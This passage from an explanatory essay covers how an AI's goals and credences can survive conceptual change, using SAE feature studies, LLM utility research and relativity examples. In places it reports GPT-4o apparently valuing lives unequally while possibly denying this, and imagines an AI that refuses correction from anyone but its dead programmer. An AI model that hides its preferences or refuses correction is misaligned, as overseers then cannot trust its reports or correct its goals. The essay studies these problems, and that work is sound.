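Exact redundancy is rare, so the theorems also cover approximate cases. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches usually give the same answer unless the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer from the first, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that the coin's bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits. So if Carol had only the concept "mostly heads" and later learned to think in terms of bias, she could still say almost exactly which coins her old concept applied to.

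The theorem guarantees that g exists but gives no method for finding it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents. For a network, g might be a very complicated function of the activations. Some pairs of observables have no natural latent, and a new model might leave part of the connection between X₁ and X₂ unexplained. Even a perfect g for "diamond" doesn't determine how much the agent values each isotope.

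The guarantee also stops applying in the example of the faces and words. In the training pictures, the face and the word each reveal whether the picture is "happy", and once the agent knows that, the details of the face presumably tell it nothing more about the lettering. "Happy" is then a natural latent over the face and the word. But the agent's new model gives some credence to mismatched pictures, so the old and new models no longer make the same predictions about faces and words, as the theorem requires. The concept splinters because the face and the word can now disagree. If the two mismatched kinds of picture have a credence of 0.1 each, the word leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the person is smiling.

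### Do networks contain a fixed stock of concepts?

The most direct way to find a network's old and new concepts would be to read them from its activations. Researchers often try this with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and describe the concept it seems to represent.

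Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that SAEs don't always find the same complete list of basic concepts, because the features depend on the size of the dictionary. Such a list would let engineers run an SAE before and after further training and compare the results. The paper describes an earlier example of feature splitting, in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, and a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded characters.

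To compare dictionaries, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a feature improved the approximation, the feature had captured something the smaller SAE had missed. If the approximation got worse, the feature mostly duplicated features in the smaller SAE, and they could swap it with those counterparts. For the language model GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE had no close match in an SAE with 768 features. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

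GPT-2 stayed the same and only the researchers' dictionary changed, even though splitting looks like refinement and a feature that captures something new looks a little like expansion. If an engineer retrained a network and then saw "base64" divide into three features, they could conclude that the network had learned a distinction only if the same SAE settings had failed to find it before retraining, and chance or dictionary size did not explain the failure.

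Larger dictionaries also contain features that look like combinations. Leask and colleagues trained a further SAE on the features of a 49,152-feature dictionary, and it broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including science, fame, Germany and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the features.

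They use three colours and three shapes to illustrate how such combinations arise. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", because describing an object then takes one feature instead of two.

This example is less of a problem for the awareness-growth rules than it looks. The rules apply to an algebra of propositions, and both dictionaries generate the same algebra. "Blue" means "blue square or blue circle or blue triangle", so a value for "blue" would carry over.

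Feature absorption is more troublesome. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from earlier research, in which a feature for words starting with L may fail to respond to "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Suppose engineers attached a value to an SAE's "diamond" feature, and a later dictionary had a separate feature for black diamonds. The "diamond" feature might stop responding to black diamonds, which would then lose their value even if the network represented them exactly as before.

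#### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose found that the features can change even when the network, the data and the dictionary size stay the same. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired off the features to make the matches as close as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if it and its partner pointed in nearly the same direction. In the language model Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, 42 per cent were. Even when they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

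Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so they weren't all noise. Overlap rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher with an older type of SAE. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, but it compared only two seeds.

A larger study had more encouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75 per cent, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75 per cent average isn't directly comparable with the 30 and 42 per cent, because the networks and dictionaries were different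 and several features could be matched to the same one.

Removing stable features also damaged the approximation much more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being less active. Stable features tended to respond to phrases and broader meanings, while unstable ones tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. If designers mostly care about broad concepts, they may be able to match many of the relevant features.

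The unstable features differed individually across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the space of activations. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that each SAE often divides a shared region in its own way. If so, a goal that depends on a particular feature might have no counterpart in another SAE's dictionary. But a value that is a weighted sum of the activations themselves would need no translation, because it doesn't depend on how an SAE divides the region.

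All these networks are small by current standards, so the percentages may not hold for the largest ones. Even a perfectly stable feature wouldn't be a proposition with a credence. A feature for diamonds might be equally active whether the network is given the sentence "The box contains diamonds" or "The box contains no diamonds."

### Is there a desirability function to carry over?

Even with an embedding, conservative desirability extension needs old desirabilities to preserve. A diamond maximizer has them because its designers wrote its utility function. Developers train language models to produce text that people approve of, but nobody gives the models a list of how good each possible state of the world is.

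Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to recover such a list from the models' answers. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer; the models had to answer A or B. They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

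They then fitted a utility to each outcome x, with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x) to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is 1 point better on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

These utilities fitted the larger models' preferences better. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle, a sign of incoherence in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

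One of the tests closely resembles Jeffrey's averaging formula. Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of an uncertain outcome, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, with the average utility of the more specific ways it could happen, such as wins for particular candidates. The two values were closer in more capable models. It only makes sense to ask whether an agent's desirabilities survive a refinement if the agent satisfies this averaging condition.

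GPT-4o's utilities also had the disturbing implication that it would give up about ten lives in the United States to save one in Japan, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Designers who applied a conservative rule to these utilities would preserve that preference along with the rest.

#### Are the utilities an artefact of the questions?

Forcing a model to choose can create a ranking that wouldn't otherwise appear. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used rating scales to re-examine how much models value lives in different countries. The scores formed a hierarchy much like the one Mazeika and colleagues had found when the scale had no midpoint for valuing the lives equally, but they were more uniform across countries when it had one. If the model was roughly indifferent at the start, a procedure that preserved this hierarchy would preserve something the questionnaire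 had helped to create.

Preferences may also fail to extend to new options. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one. For example, if it prefers a diamond to a holiday, and a flawless diamond to an ordinary one, it should also prefer the flawless diamond to the holiday.

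For each model, this produced 3,000 sequences of seven choice rates, and a sequence passed if the rate never fell from one version to the next.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, so coherence did not increase steadily with scale. The test is strict, since a sequence fails if the rate dips by a single trial in 20, but a model that ignored the improvements and chose every version equally often would still pass. The results are consistent with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found among their fixed outcomes, but they suggest that a utility function can describe a model's choices among one set of outcomes and still predict its choices among slightly different ones poorly. That is a serious weakness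 if the point is to extend the function to new concepts.

Adding an option can also change how a model chooses between the existing ones. Suppose a model chooses a safe investment over a risky one three times out of four. If a third investment is added that is plainly worse than one of these, the odds between the first two should still be three to one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that adding such an option routinely changed the odds. This doesn't violate the ratio rule, because these are odds of choosing, not credences, and a bad investment isn't a new concept. Still, models that respond this way to a familiar kind of option may not keep their old preferences when they encounter an unfamiliar one.

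The same paper does show that its method can detect a utility function when a model has one. The researchers trained an open-source model to have a known attitude to risk, and the method recovered that attitude from choices the model had not seen in training.

#### Do the utilities affect what models do?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the measurements on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then told the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and said that if an entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model ranked either high or low.

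Other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome was attached to each piece of work. They preferred the work attached to the highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. When the instructions explicitly called for effort, the work improved in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could have done better work and the judges could recognise it.

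This is good evidence that a high utility doesn't act as a reward for writing well. It is weaker evidence that the utilities have no effect on behaviour, because a model trained to be helpful might do its usual job whatever the reward. Choices between actions may be a better test. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain outcomes and found that preferences inferred from those choices described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. Designers who want a record of a model's old values should probably record its choices as well as its stated preferences.

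Evidence also comes from inside the networks. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between tasks, and found a direction in the activations that predicted their preferences. In Gemma, adding this direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other could move the probability that the model chose the first task from about 1 per cent to about 99 per cent.

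A weighted sum of activations that guides choice is close to what a conservative rule would need, but what it favours depends on the persona the model is playing. In Gemma, this sum was higher for benign tasks than for harmful ones under the default assistant persona. When a prompt told the model to play an evil persona, the order reversed. Gilg and colleagues looked for a set of preferences shared by all the personas and found no clear evidence of one. The designers would therefore have to decide which persona's desirabilities to preserve. A change in values after retraining might also only mean that the model had switched to a different persona.

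#### English sentences as an embedding

These studies avoid the problem of matching internal features because their outcomes are English sentences. If engineers ask a model to compare "the run yields a gem" with "the run yields dust" before and after further training, they can match each sentence to itself. They could then check whether training had preserved the differences between the old utilities. None of these studies follows a single model while it gains a concept, but their methods would allow it.

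A model can keep its ranking of sentences while applying them to different things, so comparing rankings can miss the change. Suppose one model takes "a happy picture" to mean a picture of someone smiling, and its successor takes it to mean a picture marked HAPPY. Both might prefer "a happy picture" to "a sad picture" by the same margin. To discover the difference, the engineers would have to show both models a smiling face marked SAD. They will think of doing this only if they already suspect that the word and the face might not match.

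## What if an old concept is reinterpreted or given up?

The newer model represents both smiling faces and the word HAPPY, so engineers who suspected a confusion between them could test for it. But sometimes an old concept has no exact counterpart in the new model. The awareness-growth rules then have no matching concept to carry the old credences and desirabilities over to, and someone has to repair the goal before anyone can check whether the agent has kept it.

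### When no embedding exists

An embedding must preserve the logical relations among the old propositions. The counterpart of "A and B" must be the conjunction of A's counterpart and B's counterpart, and the same goes for "or" and "not". In an expansion, "not" means "not, given the old domain". Different old propositions must also have different counterparts.

Case (c), in which a theory of fields replaces a theory of atoms, breaks the last condition. Suppose two carbon atoms occupy two places in a crystal, and AIXI-atomic gives credence 0.9 to "atom 1 is on the left and atom 2 is on the right" and 0.1 to the reverse. In quantum field theory, swapping two identical atoms makes no difference, so both propositions correspond to "there is a carbon atom in each place". The ratio rule would then require a nine-to-one ratio between the credences in the two propositions, even though they now correspond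 to the same one.

This doesn't harm a diamond maximizer, because its utility function counts atoms without distinguishing one from another. Its designers could leave out the propositions about individual atoms and look for an embedding of the rest. But an agent whose goal was to keep one particular atom in a ring would lose its goal. Only the part of the old algebra that the goal depends on needs a counterpart in the new one.

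Bonds are more of a problem because the goal does depend on them. AIXI-atomic's list for a carbon atom either includes a neighbour or leaves it out. In the new theory, atoms share electrons to varying degrees, so someone has to decide how much sharing counts as a bond.

### Who exists now in a distant galaxy?

In Newtonian physics, two events are either simultaneous or one comes first. In relativity, observers moving at different velocities can disagree about the order of distant events without any of them being wrong. Events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, which is a coordinate system for observers moving at a particular velocity.

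The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) describes a goal that this change would damage. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds a powerful AI that cares only about people who exist now. This is a crude version of the person-affecting view in ethics, whose more sophisticated defenders treat future people as real. The programmer dies, and the AI accepts corrections from nobody else. Later, when people from Earth have settled other galaxies, the AI has to use a relativistic model to work out which of them exist "now".

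The AI could look for a translation that doesn't depend on a reference frame. All observers agree about whether a light signal could travel from one event to another, so "A is before B" might become "a signal could travel from A to B". "A and B are simultaneous" would become "no signal could travel between them in either direction".

The proposed translation works for two events but fails for three. Let A be noon today on Earth, C noon tomorrow on Earth, and B a birth in a distant galaxy that no signal could connect with either. Under the translation, B is simultaneous with both A and C, but A comes before C. In the old model, two events that are simultaneous with a third must be simultaneous with each other, so the agent gave this combination a credence of zero, but the new model makes it certain. The translation doesn't preserve "and", so it isn't an embedding.

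If the AI sticks to a single frame, it does get an embedding. "Simultaneous" becomes "simultaneous in this frame", and all the old logical relations still hold. But there are infinitely many frames, and the AI can obey both awareness-growth rules with any of them. *Ontological Crises* says the choice of a standard frame is somewhat arbitrary and leaves open how hard it would be to find one without strange results.

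The AI could instead use whatever frame it is in at the time, which *Ontological Crises* takes to be the closest match to what the programmer had in mind. But this frame keeps changing. The equator moves at about 465 metres a second as the Earth turns. Suppose an AI on the equator is moving towards a galaxy 100 million light years away, in the plane of the equator. Its "now" in that galaxy is about 155 years later than it would be for an AI at rest. Twelve hours later, when it is moving away, its "now" there is about 155 years earlier than for an AI at rest. (These figures ignore the expansion of space.) Someone born there between those two dates would count at first, but not twelve hours later. The AI might launch a ship to help her and then call it back.

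### Four kinds of conceptual change

How much the rules can do depends on what has happened to the old concept.

| What happens to the concept | Example | Is there an embedding? | Credences under the ratio rule | Values under conservative desirability extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It splits | "Hot" covered both fires and chilli peppers | Yes, if "hot" becomes "high in temperature or spicy" | "Hot" keeps its credence, but the split is free | The two kinds must average to the old value |
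| Its reference is corrected | Heat is the motion of particles, not a fluid | Yes, once someone finds the new referent | Old ratios carry over | The new referent gets the old value |
| It holds only approximately | Chemical bonds | One for each cut-off | Nearly the same for every sensible cut-off | May differ greatly between cut-offs |
| It is dropped | Ghosts, if the new model has no such concept | No | No result | No result |

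A split is like the isotope case if the old concept meant "one or the other". If the concept rested on the assumption that the two always went together, as "happy" did for faces and words, there are several embeddings, and someone has to choose one of them.

One concept can change in different ways in different places. Simultaneity still holds approximately on Earth, but the approximation is useless for distant galaxies. Someone in an airliner and someone on the ground will disagree about the timing of events on opposite sides of the planet by at most about 35 billionths of a second, which is too small a difference to justify revising a goal about people alive today.

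Approximation is also safer for beliefs than for goals. The bonds in diamond are about 0.154 nanometres long. Suppose one definition of diamond allows bonds of up to 0.16 nanometres and another allows up to 0.20, and the two disagree about only one stone in a million. An agent's credence that its next stone is diamond will be almost the same under either. But if carbon with stretched bonds costs half as much to make, an agent that uses the looser definition in its goal will make nothing else, and the definitions will disagree about every stone it makes. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* argues more generally that an approximate value function is almost never good enough once something optimises it.

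Dropping a concept is different from learning that nothing falls under it. Suppose an agent can build either a shrine or a hospital, and has credence 0.9 that ghosts exist. The shrine is worth 20 if there are ghosts and 0 if there aren't, while the hospital is worth 5 either way. The shrine's expected value is 18, so the agent would build the shrine. If it learns that there are no ghosts, it conditionalises and builds the hospital instead. It still has the concept of a ghost, and its old attitudes already covered a world without ghosts.

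An agent that was certain ghosts exist has no attitudes toward a world without them. If its new model has no concept of a ghost, it can't even express the thought that ghosts don't exist.

### What carries over between theories?

Philosophers of science have asked how much of a Bayesian's beliefs should survive a change of theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She expects 1 per cent of dishes from a clean kitchen to be infected, and 20 per cent from a dirty one. All five tests are positive. The chance of five positives is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, if the kitchen is clean, and 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125, if it is dirty. If she began with equal credence in each, she should now think a dirty kitchen about 3.2 million times as likely as a clean one.

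Such an unlikely result makes her think of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always come out positive. If she treats all three hypotheses as equally likely before the tests, contamination is now 3,125 times as likely as a dirty kitchen. The ratio of dirty to clean is still 3.2 million to one, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

In this framework, each hypothesis consists of probabilities for possible observations, so the old hypotheses keep their content as long as the old and new theories describe the same observations. The inspector had recorded five dishes as infected. Once she doubts the strips, she has to reinterpret this as five dishes that appeared infected, but the positive results stay the same.

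As in the fullerene case, the inspector's values may need to be mapped to her new concepts differently from her beliefs. She treated "the dish is infected" and "the strip is positive" as equivalent until she doubted the strips. As evidence, the old proposition corresponds to "the strip is positive." But if she disliked infected dishes because they make customers ill, her dislike should stay attached to the infection. If it were attached to positive strips instead, she could satisfy it by throwing the strips away, which would not protect customers.

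Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that they haven't considered changes to the space of possible observations, which are generally more radical than changes of theory. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide show that even where this framework applies, keeping the ratios loses the standard guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. They offer a forward-looking version of the framework that keeps a form of the guarantee.

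Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, arrange theories in levels, with general frameworks that generate more specific hypotheses. Suppose an investigator fitting a curve to her data gives a credence of 0.6 to a framework that generates only straight lines, and 0.4 to one that generates quadratic curves, a tenth of which are straight. Her credence in a straight line is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If she abandons the first framework, it falls to 0.1. "The line is straight" still means what it did before, so the embedding poses no difficulty, but the ratio of her credence in it to her credence in "the line is curved" has gone from 16:9 to 1:9. Old ratios can therefore change a great deal even when every concept survives.

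General concepts may last longer than specific ones. In another of their examples, a medical framework allows behaviour to cause diseases and diseases to cause symptoms, but not behaviour to cause symptoms directly. If factory workers start getting chest pains and no known disease fits, a learner with this framework will infer a new disease. A goal of reducing disease would still apply after this discovery, but a goal that listed the known diseases would miss the new one.

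This works only if the framework stays in place. Henderson and colleagues require the whole hierarchy to be fixed in advance, so they can model what the philosopher John Earman calls weak revolutions, where the new theory was already a possibility within the old space, but not strong ones, which bring in completely new possibilities. They doubt that pure strong revolutions are common, because older frameworks usually turn out to have guided the change. Even so, designers can't be sure that a general concept will last, since relativity gave up absolute simultaneity, which was about as general as any concept in Newtonian physics.

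### Rebuilding the value from new parts

Astronomers still believed in the Sun after learning that the Earth goes round it. In the Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky recommends the same attitude to values. If X turns out to be made of Y, then by default we should feel about Y as we felt about X.

Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing fast particles doesn't give them a warm feeling, so they might decide that the universe contains no real warmth. Yudkowsky replies that science has shown only that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe. To stop caring about heat, they would also have to judge that it can be valuable only if it is basic.

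This default supplies the embedding that the awareness-growth rules lack when a concept's reference is corrected. The embedding comes from "X is made of Y", and conservative desirability extension can then transfer the value.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that rationality requires the transfer. A person confused about heat could end up valuing the motion of particles, or could lose all interest in warmth. Either way she would be consistent and wouldn't want to switch to the other view. He appeals instead to people who haven't yet made up their minds, arguing that it doesn't seem sensible to become an agent for whom everything has zero utility. That is a reasonable appeal to a person, but an AI may not share the intuition behind it, and AIXI-atomic, which is already consistent, would not be persuaded.

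The default also has exceptions. Suppose people had come to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warm things good. When they discovered there was no caloric, they could look for the nearest thing to it, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky thinks they would do better to go back to their original feelings about warmth and start again. He says much the same about someone who believes that goodness is whatever God wants and then stops believing in God.

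Going back can undo too much. Yudkowsky notes that Christian beliefs about equal souls seem to have helped people conclude that slavery was wrong. Someone who stopped believing in souls and discarded everything she had concluded from them might discard her opposition to slavery too. He leaves open how much of a person's explicit moral theory to keep. The question is harder for an AI, because a goal written as a formula has no earlier feelings behind it. The AI could only go back to what its designers wanted, which it may not know.

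Simultaneity is harder to reinterpret this way, because relativity gives a different candidate for "the present" in a distant galaxy for every reference frame, instead of showing what the present is made of. Arbital suggests asking what you would have valued if you had always known the facts. But *Ontological Crises* describes it as mind-boggling, when thinking in relativistic terms, to classify people as real or unreal by a time coordinate. Someone who had always thought in those terms might never have adopted the AI's goal. If so, Arbital's test suggests giving the goal up, although the default was to rescue it.

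### Attaching value to high-level propositions

Perhaps an AI's goal doesn't need to refer to the world's basic physical parts. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposes attaching value to propositions in the algebra of Jeffrey and Bolker instead of to basic physical states. He considers this view conservative and close to ordinary Bayesian expected utility theory. It grew out of a thought about Armstrong's research.

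On this approach, a diamond maximizer that learns about fields can keep the proposition "the run yields diamond" and add propositions about fields alongside it. Suppose it values diamond at 10 and the absence of diamond at −10, and thinks that a certain pattern in the fields, F, is 99 per cent likely to be diamond. If F matters only as a sign of diamond, then

V(F) = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

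The agent can now pursue F, though nobody has defined diamond in terms of fields. This seems a real improvement on AIXI-atomic.

But this value depends on the agent being 99 per cent confident of diamond given F, and the ratio rule doesn't determine that probability because F is a new proposition. An agent with the wrong credences could be just as confident that a picture on its webcam meant diamond, whatever had produced the picture, and would then value the picture at 9.8 too. The designers would no longer have to translate the utility function, but they would have to make sure that the agent connected its old concepts to the new ones sensibly.

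A proposition can also stay in an agent's algebra without corresponding to anything. The AI that cares about people who exist now could keep believing that one reference frame is the true one, even though no experiment could identify it. Its attitudes would be coherent, and it could obey both awareness-growth rules. But it would decide which distant people to help based on a fact that relativity gives it no reason to believe in.

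### Values that may refer to nothing

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* explains why this difficulty is hard to avoid. People care whether others are happy, not just whether they seem happy, so their values depend on more than what they observe. Their values also don't depend directly on basic physics, because people had values before anyone knew about quantum fields. Wentworth concludes that human values are a function of latent variables in people's models of the world. Some of these variables, such as trees, correspond to real patterns, but others, such as ghosts, probably don't correspond to anything.

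An AI that wants to help therefore faces a dilemma. Its predictions may be wrong if it uses the person's model of the world, but the things she values may not be defined in its own model. Making the AI's model more accurate doesn't remove the problem, because the mistaken concepts are in her model, which the AI's designers can't choose.

It also limits how much the AI can learn by asking. Suppose it shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, one of which contains a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show the genocide, she will rank the worlds equally. If they show it in some worlds, through news reports of mass graves, the AI may learn only that she prefers genocides that stay out of the news. The AI also can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people she can never affect.

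In a discussion below the post, Wentworth argues that a general method for matching concepts between models is probably possible if it can return an error when there is no match. His later work on natural latents is one attempt to say when a match must exist. Returning an error would be a useful safeguard, because AIXI-atomic would be much less dangerous if it stopped when it found no diamonds in its best model, instead of maximising them in an imaginary universe.

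The error message would not specify what the AI should do next. One commenter argues that designers shouldn't impose a translation from outside. People often discover that something they valued doesn't exist, and the commenter thinks the AI should learn how people would want such cases handled, which may differ from how they actually handle them. Wentworth agrees that there is no obviously correct way to deal with the errors.

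### Can changing a value be a way of keeping it?

The agent that switched from shrines to hospitals changed what it pursued but kept its values, because it had always preferred hospitals if there were no ghosts. If it had gone on building shrines after discovering that there were none, it would have failed to preserve those values. When an agent's old attitudes already cover what it discovers, they determine what it should do.

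In most of the hard cases, though, the agent had no attitude to the discovery beforehand. Its designers could then ask whether they would endorse the revised goal, but their first reaction may be a poor guide. An Arbital article considers letting one person look at the outcome of a proposed revision and reject the revision if the outcome horrifies them. But it notes that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little later people would think of a glorious death in battle.

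The reasons behind the old goal are more helpful, if anyone knows them. *Ontological Crises* suggests two ways to interpret "people who exist now" that don't depend on a reference frame. The AI could count only people whose births it could in principle have observed by now. This makes some sense if the programmer thought people weren't real until someone could observe them. Or it could count everyone whose birth it can no longer affect, which would fit a programmer worried about choosing who gets to exist. The AI might also decide that the programmer's view was a mistake and guess what he would have wanted without it. *Ontological Crises* favors this option if the programmer would have abandoned the view himself, but describes the loss of control as unsettling.

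Whether one of the first two interpretations preserves the programmer's value depends on which reason he had. On Earth, both interpretations agree almost perfectly with the ordinary meaning of "now", because light crosses the planet's diameter in less than a twentieth of a second, so his behaviour there would tell us almost nothing about his reason. But in the galaxy 100 million light years away, the second interpretation would include 200 million years' worth of births that the first leaves out.

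## Can an agent prepare for concepts it cannot yet state?

The programmer who wanted his AI to care about people who exist now couldn't have told it which reference frame to use, because his Newtonian picture had only one "now". But he could have known that theories in physics change, and built an AI that expected some of its concepts to fail. Such an AI would need to leave room for possibilities it can't describe, put some value on them, and decide how far to trust the preferences it will have once it understands them.

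### Room for "something else"

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that every rational agent needs a catch-all, but they think it natural to give one to an agent that suspects it is missing something. Their "subjective catch-all" covers a broad class of possibilities that the agent thinks it may later be able to spell out, rather than everything it has in fact overlooked, which the agent couldn't grasp.

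An agent has grounds to suspect that there are possibilities it cannot yet state when a situation is new or complicated, or resembles earlier ones that surprised it. The main example is a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried this on the necessary scale, and most of the side effects are unknown. A policy-maker can still evaluate the plan by including a catch-all for outcomes she cannot yet describe. If major new technologies have mostly brought unpleasant surprises, she can give the catch-all a negative value.

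The diamond agent could reason in the same way. Suppose its old furnace always makes dust, worth 10. The agent has a credence of 0.9 that a new furnace would give familiar results, worth 15 on average, and 0.1 that it would give something else. If "something else" is worth −60, the new furnace is worth 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × (−60) = 7.5, and the agent keeps the old one. Someone who knew the other numbers and saw the agent refuse the new furnace could infer that it valued the catch-all "something else" at −35 or less.

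Once an agent has a catch-all such as "something else", any discovery it anticipates is formally a refinement of it, so conservative desirability extension requires the catch-all to keep its old value. Suppose that value is −60, and the agent then conceives of fullerenes, gives them half the catch-all's credence and values them at 0. The rest of the catch-all must fall to −120. A harmless discovery would therefore make the agent more afraid of further ones, whereas most people would become less afraid.

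### A utility for the unknown

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, final version 2017), Karni and Vierø add a catch-all to their own theory. It is an abstract consequence, x, which means "none of the above" and may stand for one unknown consequence, many, or none.

In their example, a patient chooses between two drugs. The old drug has been in use for so long that she rules out unknown side effects. The new one has done better in tests, but nobody knows its long-term effects. Suppose her credences are these:

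| Old drug | New drug | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | 0.4 |
| Fails | Works | 0.2 |
| Works | Fails | 0.1 |
| Fails | Fails | 0.1 |
| Works | Unknown effect | 0.1 |
| Fails | Unknown effect | 0.1 |

If success is worth 10 and failure 0, the old drug is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The new drug is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × u(x), where u(x) is the utility of an unknown effect, so she should take it only if she considers an unknown effect better than failure. Karni and Vierø's original theory could not represent x. A patient who considered only the first four rows would give the new drug a 75 per cent chance of success and the old one 62.5 per cent, and would take the new drug however much she feared unknown effects.

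Karni and Vierø want to derive u(x) from choices, so they need bets whose prizes are unknown consequences. A promise to deliver "whatever new consequence turns up" is meaningless if nothing new turns up. They therefore allow such a prize only in states where at least one act has an unknown result, because somebody could keep the promise in those states.

The resulting number measures the agent's fear, excitement or indifference towards the unknown. It is the same for every act, so a new drug and an old one with equal chances of an unknown effect get equal credit or blame for it. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, regard a general attitude to surprise as a last resort, because it replaces the content of the unknown outcome with a fact about the agent. That criticism seems even stronger for an AI, because its designers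 care much more about whether an unknown by-product will poison someone than about whether their system enjoys novelty.

Karni and Vierø's model allows an agent to expect either fewer or more surprises after a discovery. They give the examples of explorers, who had less of the Earth left to find after each voyage, and the discovery of DNA's structure, which raised questions nobody had thought to ask. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the model to decisions over long periods, which a long-running AI would face. But the 2014 theory still assumes as an axiom that an agent keeps its attitudes to risk among familiar consequences. It allows for new consequences but doesn't explain how to protect the values of old ones.

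### How likely is a surprise?

The patient's credence of 0.2 in an unknown effect was arbitrary. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) gives a rule for calculating such credences when an agent draws objects one at a time and doesn't know what kinds there are.

Before the first draw, the agent can't name any of the objects. It can still consider the proposition that the first and third draws will be the same and the second different, because this identifies objects only by when they appear. If each draw works in much the same way, the agent might consider that pattern exactly as likely as one in which the first two draws match and the third doesn't. Suppose it also thinks that the chance of something new depends only on how many draws there have been and how many of them were new, and that the chance of a familiar kind depends only on the number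 of draws and how often that kind has come up. Its credences then follow a rule with two parameters, α and θ. After T draws that have produced k kinds,

P(new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ),

P(a kind seen n times) = (n − α) / (T + θ).

A higher θ means the agent initially expects more novelty, and a higher α means each novelty it encounters increases that expectation more.

Suppose a furnace has made dust six times, graphite three times and a gem once. With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, the chance of something new on the next run is (0.5 × 3 + 1) / 11, or about 0.23. If that run produces a fullerene, the credences change as follows:

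| Next result | Before the fullerene | After the fullerene |
|---|---|---|
| Dust | 0.500 | 0.458 |
| Graphite | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| Gem | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| Fullerene | – | 0.042 |
| Something new | 0.227 | 0.250 |

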